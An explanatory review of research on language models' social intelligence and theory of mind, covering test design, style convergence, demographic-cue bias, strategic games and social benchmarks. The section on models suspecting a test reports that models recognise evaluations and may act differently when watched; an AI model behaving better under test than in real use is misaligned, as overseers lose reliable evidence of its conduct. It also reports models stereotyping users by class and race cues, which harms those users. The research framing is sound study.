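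To run the test with a different person, researchers have to tell the model who is writing, because it can't see him. Suppose they add an earlier line in which the man says he is an oncology nurse. The reply might become more technical just because "nurse" often appears near technical language. A response to a less direct clue would be better evidence, such as a mention that he spent his night shift explaining scans to other people's families. If the reply doesn't change, the model may still have detected the clue, since the company may have instructed it to treat all users alike.

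Changing the wording is also difficult because wording is evidence about a person. If the son switches from "has it spread?" to "nodal involvement", he may have been reading medical papers, and a more detailed reply could be right. Translating his messages into another language is a safer change. But a system could pass this test by giving everyone the same cautious answer, so researchers need to combine it with the test that keeps the words and changes the person.

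For the invented convention, suppose the son's young daughter is reading over his shoulder, so he asks the chatbot to call the cancer "the weather". Later he asks how the weather might look by spring. The chatbot could answer by copying, because his definition is still in the text. Gilestro mentions *induction heads*, parts of a network that complete patterns from earlier in a text, which explain a substantial fraction of what language models learn within a conversation. A harder version brings in the son's sister, who has never heard the code, and the chatbot should take into account that she won't understand it. If it fails late in a long conversation, it may simply have lost track of the definition.

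In the test of choice, researchers could ask the chatbot how the son would react to survival figures, and later have it write a summary for him to read alone. If it predicts that he would panic but opens the summary with the figures, it hasn't used its prediction. The test only works if the usual way of writing a summary is wrong for him, since otherwise the chatbot could pass out of habit. It could also fail for another reason, such as a company rule that every summary must include survival figures. Or the task might require more planning than the model can manage. Hu and colleagues call extra requirements like this *auxiliary demands*, and recommend control tasks that check whether the model can meet them.

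Changing the user model directly avoids some of these difficulties, because the words stay the same. But researchers may change something else by mistake. If they try to make the model represent the son as a cancer specialist and the reply then uses more technical terms, the state they changed could represent medical language in general rather than anything about him. One check is to ask the model what his sister knows, since that answer shouldn't change. Hu and colleagues warn that looking inside models is "not a cure-all", because researchers still have to decide which internal features matter and what they mean, and those decisions depend on how they define theory of mind.

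The wording of a test can also give away the answer or hide it. In one example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually kept there. In a published test, an engineer finds a hard drive with the wrong label, and her boss tells her to ignore it. The story introduces the label with the word "confusingly", which suggests that someone will be confused, but the expected answer is that she isn't.

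Since these tests go wrong in different ways, passing several kinds is better evidence than passing one kind many times. Researchers writing on The Ethics Blog (2025) recommend a similar approach to the gaming problem in consciousness research, combining indicators of a system's structure, functions and social surroundings. If a system passed two tests that each had a likelihood ratio of 4, even odds would become 16 to 1, provided the results were independent on each reading. If a single shortcut could produce both passes, the second pass would add very little evidence.

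### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests are weaker evidence if the system can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one between 76% and 89% of the time, counting ties as half, whereas guessing would give 50%. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

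These results show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they think about being tested unprompted or act on it. Other evidence suggests that some do. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. They also cite experiments in which changing models' internal awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour.

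If a chatbot is especially tactful when a prompt looks like a test, it may pass whether or not it would be tactful with the real son. Passing is then likely on both readings, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

However, noticing a test is a form of sensitivity to context. A job candidate who realises that a friendly chat in the lift is part of the interview has understood something about the people involved. A model that notices a test may likewise have worked out what the testers want, or it may only have learnt what test questions look like. Style does affect how models tell tests from real use. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, all six models rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, mainly because of how the transcripts were written rather than what the users had asked for.

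### Both readings could be partly right

The calculations of odds assume that only one of the readings is true. But what people write depends on who they are, so a system may need to represent people in order to reproduce the patterns in their language. Suppose a model has to predict whether the son's next message will ask for survival figures, and his messages so far could have come from a frightened layman or a calm nurse:

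P(asks | text) = P(asks | text, layman) × P(layman | text) + P(asks | text, nurse) × P(nurse | text)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance the writer is a layman, who would ask 10% of the time, and a 20% chance he is a nurse, who would ask 70% of the time. The probability that he asks is then (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.22, or 22%.

A model could reach this number by estimating who is writing. It could also have learnt that messages like these lead to that question 22% of the time, without estimating anything about the writer. The equation is true in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which method the model uses. But an estimate of the writer is useful for many other predictions, such as whether he will understand a scan report or what he will ask about treatment. Training a model to predict text may therefore lead it to form such estimates.

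Gilestro describes a 2024 experiment in which Karvonen trained a small language model to predict moves in written records of chess games. Probes could recover both the positions of the pieces and the players' skill from the model's internal activity. Strong and weak players make different moves, so information about their skill helps predict their next moves. Karvonen could also manipulate the model's representation of skill.

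A sceptic can answer that the model represents skill only because this helps it predict moves, which isn't the same as understanding a player. Gilestro accepts this as a fair interpretation, but points out that a sceptic who argues this has given up the simplest version of the pattern reading, in which a model tracks only which words tend to appear together.

The pattern reading claims that adaptation comes from regularities in human language and that the system has no grasp of the people involved. Only the second claim conflicts with the capability reading, so the odds should compare the two readings on that point. Hu and colleagues suggest testing the first claim by training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" and comparing their theory of mind. If the models trained without those words did much worse, that would show that the ability depends on particular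 patterns in language, but it would still be an ability.

The answer may also differ between parts of social intelligence. A model could represent how much the son knows about medicine and use this whenever it explains something to him, but have no representation of what he has told his sister. The capability reading would then be right about its explanations, and the pattern reading about how it deals with the rest of the family.

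## Do models adapt to the person or to the wording?

If the son writes short, plain messages and gets short, plain answers, the chatbot may have adapted to him, or it may only have continued the style of his messages. Adaptation in style is the easiest kind to measure, so researchers have studied it a lot. A few experiments from 2026 also separate who a user is from how that user writes.

### Measuring a match

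A common measure of linguistic convergence compares a countable feature, such as length, in two neighbouring messages:

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two values, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of which value is larger. If the son writes 10 words, a 30-word answer scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5, and a 12-word answer scores 1 − 2/22, or about 0.91. Equal lengths score 1. The formula also works for proportions. If pronouns make up 8% of his words and 12% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

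The formula gives the same result if you swap a and b, so it can't show who adapted to whom. It also can't show whether anyone adapted, because two people who always write 10-word messages match perfectly without adapting. Researchers therefore have to compare the score with what chance would produce.

### Models in other people's conversations

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had models take over one side of 2,707 English dialogues from three collections: film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written by language learners. A model read the first five turns and then wrote every later turn for one of the speakers. The researchers measured how well each reply matched the line before it, and compared this with the match for the human line it replaced and for a random line from the same collection.

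The researchers tested sixteen models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Half were base models and half were *instruction-tuned*, meaning post-trained to follow instructions. Besides length, they measured function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "and" and "not"), the names a reply repeated, and *token novelty*, the share of a reply's words that were not in the previous line. Lower novelty means more convergence. The table shows the results for the everyday conversations.

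| | Random line | Human speaker | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length match | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.61–0.73 |
| Function-word match | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Names repeated | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4–2.2% | 3.7–6.7% |
| New words | 79% | 76% | 66–69% | 70–76% |

Pairing 16 models with three collections gave 48 cases. The models converged significantly more than the random lines in 81% of cases for length, 85% for token novelty and 100% for names. They also *over-converged*, matching the previous line significantly more closely than the human speaker had, in 62.5% of cases for length and 79.2% for token novelty.

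The 62.5% is doubtful. The paper lists identical length scores for all sixteen models on the film scripts and the radio interviews, almost certainly because someone copied a column by mistake. On the everyday conversations, 12 of the 16 models matched length less closely than the human speakers did. The researchers also cut replies off at 40 tokens, which is shorter than the average turn in the radio interviews.

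Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than base models, except that they repeated names much more often. Larger models also seemed to converge slightly less, but no correlation with size was statistically significant.

Some of the over-convergence on function words probably comes from how matches are counted. Two lines without quantifiers, such as "some", count as a match, so a model that rarely uses them scores well without adapting. Only 27% of the human lines contained a quantifier. The largest base Llama model often used fewer quantifiers than the human speaker had, and did so about as often whether or not the previous line contained one. By contrast, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47% of its replies, which lowered its score.

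Blevins and colleagues suspect that models don't converge for the social and communicative reasons that people do. Many of the documents used to train a base model have a single author, so the model may have learnt to continue any text in the same style. That would explain why base models converge more, but the researchers didn't test it, as they neither varied the training documents nor looked inside the models. They also take the models' uneven results across word classes as a sign that the mechanism differs from people's, but habits such as overusing "and" could produce uneven results even if the mechanism were the same.

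One finding doesn't fit the simplest version of their explanation. People's lines resembled their own earlier lines more than their partner's. When a model took over one speaker's part, its first reply mostly showed the same pattern, so it was following that speaker's style rather than just blending in with the whole conversation. However, labels in the prompt showed who had said each line.

### Grammar

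People also repeat each other's grammar. Someone who has just heard "I gave you the book" may be more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, looked for this repetition in the replies the sixteen models wrote for the everyday conversations. A program broke each line into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase".

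Replies from every instruction-tuned model shared more grammar rules with the previous line than human replies did. But the models' replies also used more grammar rules overall, and they overlapped more even with unrelated lines. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in a reply constant, instruction-tuned models had about 40% lower odds than base models of reusing a given rule, and they no longer reused more rules than people did. A chatbot can therefore seem more accommodating just because it writes fuller sentences.

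Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, studied longer conversations. They gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different styles of speaking and had every pair discuss what makes a day a good day. They checked whether the grammatical rules one copy used in the second half had appeared in the other copy's lines in the first half. The odds of this were about 22% higher than for copies from unrelated conversations. In 650 human phone calls, the odds were about 26% higher in the same comparison.

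They also had one pair repeat the discussion roughly 500 times and found that the two styles grew steadily more alike. This is weaker evidence of adaptation, because both copies could have been drifting back towards GPT-4o's usual style. The comparison with unrelated conversations guards against that explanation, but the repeated discussions lacked that control.

Kandra and colleagues avoid calling the result "alignment" because, they write, a language model keeps no explicit mental model of how its partner talks. They suggest that GPT-4o simply responds to a conversation it can remember word for word. Their experiment is compatible with this explanation but gives no evidence for it, since they measured only what the copies of the model wrote.

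### Real conversations with ChatGPT

In all these experiments, the models were either finishing someone else's conversation or talking to themselves. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used real chats between people and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at the time. To find out who was adapting to whom, she used a measure with a direction:

convergence of B towards A = P(B uses a feature | A has just used it) − P(B uses the feature)

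Suppose a chatbot uses a negation, such as "not", in 50% of all its replies but in 71% of its replies to messages that contain one. Its score is 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21. ChatGPT's real score for negations in English was 0.213, and its users' score was 0.081. The table gives the average scores in English, with two sets of conversations between people for comparison.

| | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
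| ChatGPT towards its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users towards ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT converged about twice as much as its users on function words and three times as much on nouns. It also converged more than its users in the other seven languages Blevins studied, which included Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Neither side consistently converged more as a conversation went on.

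The result for nouns may simply come from answering questions, since anyone who answers a question about a loan will probably write "loan". However, the people who gave technical help also answered questions, and they converged no more than the people they helped. Length could also explain the result, because the ChatGPT conversations contained about ten times as much text for the same number of turns, and a long answer is more likely to repeat the words of the question.

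### Why people mirror each other

Blevins also found that users converged towards ChatGPT about as much as people converge towards each other. Psychologists can explain this by *priming*, without assuming that users liked ChatGPT or thought of it as a person. Hearing or reading a word or construction automatically makes it more active in the mind for a while, so people are more likely to use it themselves. Blevins suggests that a chatbot can trigger the same processes in its users as a person would, just by writing fluently.

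As Kandra and colleagues explain, psychologists also describe a more deliberate process in which speakers settle on shared terms to understand each other. The son's sister might start calling the cancer "the weather" because she has heard him say it several times, or because she has worked out that he is protecting his daughter. Only the second requires insight into him, but a count of shared words would be the same in both cases.

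Style matching is therefore weak evidence for either reading, because people do it automatically whether or not they understand each other. Convergence that depends on who the partner is would be more informative. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) stresses that people's convergence partly depends on their partner. In earlier experiments, people reused a computer's words more when they believed the computer was unsophisticated. However, adjusting to a partner doesn't always mean adjusting to an individual. How far speakers aligned with a partner seemed to depend on whether the partner was a native speaker, but it made no detectable difference whether experimenters described a non-native partner as more or less proficient than the speaker.

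### Status and social class

In human conversation, people with less power tend to match their partner's style more. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested whether six models would do the same when playing pairs such as a head teacher and a teacher or a judge and a lawyer. They measured how often the models used eight types of word, including pronouns. For example, if pronouns made up 1% of head teachers' words when they talked among themselves and 4% of teachers' words, a head teacher counted as matching a teacher if pronouns made up more than 2.5% of the head teacher's words in their conversation.

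Llama 3.1 70B matched its partner on 7.1 of the eight types of word when it played the junior role and 6.4 when it played the senior one. For GPT-5, the figures were 4.2 and 4.0, close to the four of eight expected by chance. None of the differences between the roles was statistically significant. Either these models don't adjust their style to status as people do, or they do it too weakly for the experiment to detect.

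In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and captions of spoken YouTube videos from communities about poverty and frugality, and from others about pastimes such as golf and sailing. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and compared the models' continuations with the originals on 94 measures of style.

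The models reproduced some of the differences between the groups, such as the higher rate of pronouns and adverbs in the less wealthy communities, but missed or distorted most of the others. Asking for the same style, tone and diction made little difference. Telling the models the writer's class had more effect but often produced a caricature. All four then used even shorter words than the less wealthy writers when imitating them, and even longer words than the wealthier writers when imitating those. Two of the models also wrote longer posts when imitating the wealthier writers, who actually wrote shorter ones.

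The weak adaptation is partly understandable, because twenty-five words reveal little about anyone's class and the real differences between the groups were often small. On one readability scale, the two groups' Reddit posts scored at grade levels 7.04 and 7.18. The caricature is harder to excuse, because once the models had a label, they seem to have relied on a general idea of how such people write, even though the prompt included a sample of the person's own writing.

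### Imitating a family phone call

ChatGPT also produced stereotypes in a study of phone calls between Chinese parents and their grown-up children abroad. An article by one of the researchers, republished by Stuff, says they compared 240 calls with ChatGPT's simulations. But the original paper, Tantucci and Sparvoli's *AI, be less ‘stereotypical’*, says they used the first 240 turns of five calls.

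ChatGPT imitated the way family members pick up and rework each other's phrases, but it used a narrower range of words. The parents it invented mostly gave advice about things like keeping warm and looking after one's health. Recommendations made up 65% of the requests, instructions and advice in its dialogues, compared with 11% in the real calls. The real families also asked what the other person meant, refused requests and negotiated over who would write to whom. ChatGPT's families never negotiated like this, and the children usually promised to do as they were told.

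The researchers gave ChatGPT the transcripts and asked for an alternative set of conversations. It wrote both sides, so the result doesn't show how it adapts to a partner. The result does show that a model can reproduce the typical features of a kind of conversation while losing what is particular to each family, as we would expect on the pattern reading. But the prompt didn't ask for unusual families, and people who had to invent five phone calls might also fall back on clichés.

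### Separating the person from the wording

Someone's identity and way of writing usually go together, so an experimenter has to separate them. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to ask for, and whether someone had broken the law. They chose questions whose right answers did not depend on the user's race or gender.

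They then used several cues to signal that the user was Black or white. Some prompts began with a note giving the user's first name, such as Tyrone, or race. Others began with earlier chats by a user from one of the groups. To signal that the user was Black, they also translated questions into African American English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". For each question, they measured how far the cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without it.

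The same type of cue changed the models' answers in nearly the same way for different groups, with a correlation of about 0.98, where 1 means an identical pattern. Different cues for the same group had less similar effects, with an average correlation of about 0.66. Those effects should have been similar if the models had been responding to who the user was. Dialect had the most distinctive effect, with an average correlation of about 0.49 with the other cues.

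The 0.98 is less striking than it looks, partly because the typically Black and typically white names both appeared in a note, and adding any note may change a model's answers. An adviser who understood the questions should also have treated the two groups alike. But such an adviser wouldn't have changed the advice depending on how the user's race came up, and these models did. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users.

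Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of users as Black when a note described them that way, but fewer than 10% when they wrote in African American English. One of the smaller models, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of either other model. Unless OLMo 2 had information about its users that didn't show up in its guesses, the wording itself changed its advice.

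The models' guesses about users' race also seemed to matter. When the researchers separated the influences statistically, a prompt's reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The race the model guessed predicted them in seven, and more strongly than the race the researchers meant to signal. When GPT-5.2 guessed that a user was Black rather than white, the salary it suggested differed by about $1,200, but neither its medical nor its legal advice differed significantly. These are correlations, and the models guessed race in response to a separate question, so they may not have done so when giving advice. Still, there would be no reason to expect this pattern if the models responded only to wording.

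Other experiments also suggest that the form of a cue matters. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two smaller models treated users differently depending on whether they stated their identity or only wrote in a dialect. For Black users, stating their identity led to more refusals. However, the dialect prompts were artificial and contained only a sentence or so of dialect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared names, explicit statements and conversation histories signalling the same persona, and found that the results differed depending on the cue.

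Race and gender are good choices for detecting bias because they should not have affected the advice. For the same reason, they can't show whether a model adapts well to facts about a person that should affect its advice. To test that, researchers could vary the cues for something that matters, such as the son's wish not to see survival figures. He might state it directly, mention that he stopped reading the hospital leaflet when he reached the statistics, or have changed the subject in an earlier chat whenever the figures came up.

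## Do models act on what they understand about others?

A chatbot might correctly answer that the son doesn't want to see survival figures, and still include them in its next message to him. It would get full marks on most tests of theory of mind, because they only check a model's answers about other people. Recent experiments also check whether a model uses that knowledge when it chooses what to do.

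### From stories to games

The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper in which the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have one. They showed a chimpanzee videos of a man facing a problem, such as bananas he couldn't reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. Researchers later tested children with stories like Sally and Anne's, and then gave similar stories to language models.

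Kosinski initially claimed that GPT-3.5 matched nine-year-olds, but it did worse once he scored the models more strictly. In the version he published in 2024, a model got credit for a task only if it answered eight variants of a story correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

When Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people, its weak point was the faux pas test, which asks whether a speaker knew the fact that made a remark hurtful. GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't include enough information to tell. When the researchers asked which answer was more likely, it chose correctly, so it had apparently made the inference without stating it.

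In all these tests, the model answers questions about characters it will never deal with, whereas in a game it has to act in the situation itself. In 2024, Fan and colleagues had language models play ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. GPT-4 picked up some of the programs' habits but did worse than people. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* that this was the same GPT-4 that had matched people on the classic written tests.

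### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have been treating two abilities as one. *Literal theory of mind* is correctly predicting another agent's behaviour or mental state when asked. *Functional theory of mind* is choosing one's own actions well given how a particular partner behaves. Testers can usually assume that a person who makes a prediction will also act on it, but Riemer and colleagues think testers can't assume this about language models.

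They measure literal theory of mind by the percentage of a partner's moves that a model predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind, they use *regret*, which is how far the model falls short of the best possible play against that partner:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

The sum runs over all T rounds, where r*ₜ is what the best strategy would earn in round t and rₜ is what the model earned.

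This measure doesn't require the model to represent its partner internally. Riemer and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, which is also how the capability reading treats social intelligence. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a fuller definition, in which an agent's behaviour must be consistent with holding models of what others know and want, updating those models and using them to make decisions. But an agent can meet this definition without holding any such models.

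### A partner who always plays the same move

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, a player who notices should choose paper and earn nearly 1 point a round. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0 points. Its regret, the difference between the best possible average and its own, is 1.0.

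| | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama-2 70B Chat predicted 92.1% of its partner's moves but earned only about 0.14 points a round. If it had always played the move that beats its prediction, it would have failed to win 7.9% of rounds. Each failure would have left it 1.5 points short on average, because a tie scores one point less than a win and a loss scores two less. Its regret, the average number of points per round by which it fell short of always winning, would then have been 0.079 × 1.5, or about 0.119. A simple program that predicted moves by counting earlier ones, and learnt by trial and error which of its own moves scored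 well, did far better than any of the language models.

Several of the models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. Game theorists recommend this against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random. If the models learned this advice from their training text and followed it regardless of the partner, they were doing what the pattern reading predicts, but the experiment didn't test where the habit came from.

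A score of 92.1% doesn't show much understanding either, because after a long run of "rock", a language model can predict another "rock" just by continuing the list. Llama-2 without chat training, which is better suited to continuing lists, predicted the partner better than the chat version did but played worse.

Low regret doesn't show much understanding either. The simple program has the best functional theory of mind in the table by this measure, yet nobody would call it socially intelligent. It succeeds with one very predictable partner, and the definition only becomes interesting when a player succeeds with many different partners.

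Another result suggests that part of the problem was unrelated to theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues told a later model, Llama-3 70B, what its partner was about to play. A player with that information doesn't need theory of mind, but Llama-3's regret was still 0.238. It fell to 0.153 when they told the model to maximise its reward, and to 0.103 when they also removed the table of points from the prompt. They suspect that the model had trouble reasoning over a long prompt. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the game made an auxiliary demand that some models couldn't meet.

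### Reasoning models

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Riemer and colleagues also tried a small reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the gap between prediction and play reversed. Its regret against the one-move partner was 0.074, slightly lower than the simple program's, although it predicted 63.7% of the moves when asked. It did badly against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depended on the model's own, with a regret of 0.906.

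Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues tested four stronger models on a harder version of the game. The models played 300-round games against 15 programs, each with a pattern that a player could discover and exploit. One program, for example, usually played whatever would have beaten its opponent's last move. The researchers compared the results with games that 411 people had played against the same programs. Against the programs with fixed rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Against the program with the most complicated fixed rule, neither people nor models did much better than chance.

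The researchers then used an AI system to write short programs that imitated each player. The program that imitated people tracked how often the opponent had chosen each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 tracked longer sequences. None of the programs allowed for an opponent who was also trying to predict the player. These programs are hypotheses that fit the players' choices, and the models may work quite differently inside.

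Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, studied a game in which the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, and the employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and took into account what the employee expected it to do. In some games, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice before choosing whether to work or shirk.

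| | Average earnings per round | Earnings when asked to predict first | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not tested |

Asking the models to predict the employer's choices may have helped by making them vary their own, rather than by reminding them to use an understanding they already had. Without the question, GPT-4.1 worked in 5% of rounds and DeepSeek in 1%, and an employer that keeps track of an employee who always shirks will learn to inspect. When asked for predictions, the models varied their choices much more, which would have helped them even if their view of the employer was wrong. Gemini's earnings rose by more than half even though its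 predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

Without any reminder, GPT-5 did about as well as people. Sohail and colleagues also had it play rock, paper, scissors against three programs, the most sophisticated of which chose its moves on the assumption that the player was predicting them. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three. It did better against the more sophisticated programs, while people did slightly worse.

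The comparison favoured the models, which received a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit. People had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three or four seconds. Even so, GPT-5 adapted to its opponents without being prompted to, so Llama-2's failure isn't a general feature of language models.

### Working with a partner

In these games, a player only needs to know the opponent's past moves. Working with a partner often requires keeping track of what the partner has and hasn't seen. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks in a simulated house. For instance, one agent puts a bowl on a table, and another, which can't enter that room, has to confirm that the bowl is there. The first agent must realise that the second doesn't know this and use one of a limited number of messages to tell it. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete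 when they all had the same information, so failures shouldn't come from trouble moving around or handling objects.

After each attempt, the researchers also asked the agents about each other's knowledge, such as what state a partner believed the fridge was in. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed the same task in all three attempts, but they answered an average of 45% of the questions correctly. These figures aren't comparable, because the 45% is an average over single attempts and doesn't require three successes in a row. The table gives single-attempt averages for both the tasks and the questions.

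| | Standard tasks: completed / questions answered | Hard tasks: completed / questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% / 27.5% | 6.7% / 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% / 27.5% | 4.2% / 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% / 17.5% | 3.3% / 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% / 34.2% | 5.0% / 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, all four models were much better at answering questions than at acting, but on the standard tasks, both Gemini models were better at acting. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers made the hard tasks. An AI system wrote new tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that leading models had failed to complete. This selects for tasks that models fail to complete, but not for questions they fail to answer. The models even answered questions about the hard tasks better than questions about the standard ones, so the two sets must differ in something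 besides difficulty.

Juneja and colleagues read a sample of the failures and traced 93% of them to poor coordination. Agents kept information from a partner who needed it, wasted messages on the wrong partner or ignored what a partner couldn't do. A person could make any of these mistakes at work, but would rarely make them so often in tasks this small.

### SocialArena

Much of social life lacks the clear right answers that games and household tasks have, so in *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge how models behave in everyday situations. They define social intelligence in language models as the ability to infer one's own and others' mental states and to behave appropriately in a social context, while staying consistently in role. Definitions of human social intelligence don't include staying in role, because people don't normally have to make an effort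 to remain the same person.

Their benchmark, SocialArena, contains 5,702 scenarios. To cover a wide range of situations, the researchers combined six features, including how many people are involved, their relationship and whether their interests conflict. A language model then wrote the scenes. In one, two former colleagues meet for coffee. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie is still at their old employer, which is reorganising, and has worked three weekends in a row. The model being tested has to write what Alex says next.

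The model first writes out Alex's thoughts about what both of them feel, want and know, and then Alex's words and actions. At least three people compare the results from two anonymous models, judging the thoughts and behaviour separately, and explain their preferences in writing. The researchers used 17,676 votes to rank 15 models with the Elo system used in chess. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 came top with similar scores. The order changed with the situation, so a model that did well in conflicts wasn't necessarily good at romance.

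Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble acting than understanding. Their main evidence is the judges' written comments. Six of the ten most common themes concerned behaviour, and most comments on those six were negative. Models often failed to calm a conflict or see a matter through.

But people may comment more on behaviour because they care more about it, or because a clumsy remark is easier to criticise than a flawed thought. The votes also can't show that a model's behaviour is worse than its thoughts, because each vote compares either two models' thoughts or two models' behaviour.

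Two of the benchmark's other findings suggest that understanding is also a problem. Comments on the models' reasoning about mental states were mostly negative too. In a separate test, the researchers asked newer models, including GPT-5.4, to judge 152 of the comparisons by choosing one of four verdicts. The models agreed with human experts in 43% to 45% of cases, while an ordinary human judge did so in 84%. A model that understood these situations well and only had difficulty acting should have been better at recognising a good reply.

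The evidence that role-play hides weaknesses is more convincing. Comments on how well the models stayed in character were split fairly evenly between praise and criticism, unlike those on reasoning and behaviour. A model could make Alex sound like a tactful old friend without having Alex say anything that helped Jamie. Tests that mainly reward a consistent character will therefore overrate a model's social skill.

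SocialArena also has limits as a measure of social intelligence. The scenes are synthetic, and each model writes a single reply, so it never has to deal with the consequences. People judged the replies but didn't write their own, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of an ordinary person. Developers have since replaced several of the 15 models with stronger ones.

### Conversations that continue

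Testing whether a model notices that it has said the wrong thing takes more than a single reply. Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced SOTOPIA, in which two agents with private goals act out a scene together, such as bargaining over a price. The scores cover the characters' relationship as well as their goals, so an agent that gets its way by being unpleasant loses credit. On the hardest scenes, GPT-4 achieved its goals less often than people did.

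For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories. At each turning point, the player chooses what the main character says, which determines what happens next. In separate questions, the player picks the line that shows a particular social skill, such as persuasion. Chen and colleagues tested 19 models and 20 graduate students in Chinese and English. The table gives the Chinese results for the students and for DeepSeek-R1, the most successful model overall.

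| | Students | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the line that shows the skill | 80% | 78% |
| Reached the goal, all stories | 62% | 47% |
| Stories about helping, cooperating or negotiating | 65% | 54% |
| Stories about competing | 55% | 32% |
| Stories about conflict or luring someone into something | 51% | 28% |

DeepSeek-R1 recognised the skills nearly as well as the students did but was much worse at reaching goals. The students also did better at recognising skills than at reaching goals. This is partly because a player can ruin a whole story with one bad choice, whereas each question about skills stands alone.

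The model fell furthest behind when the goal required it to beat or mislead someone. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to choose kind or positive lines even when these led to failure. Post-training may have taught them to be pleasant, in which case the result reflects their inclinations more than their abilities. Whether this tendency counts against their social intelligence depends on the definition. Thorndike's confidence man would have done well in these stories, but someone who refuses to trick a friend may be acting more wisely. It is unwise, though, for a model to stay agreeable while a bully takes advantage of it.

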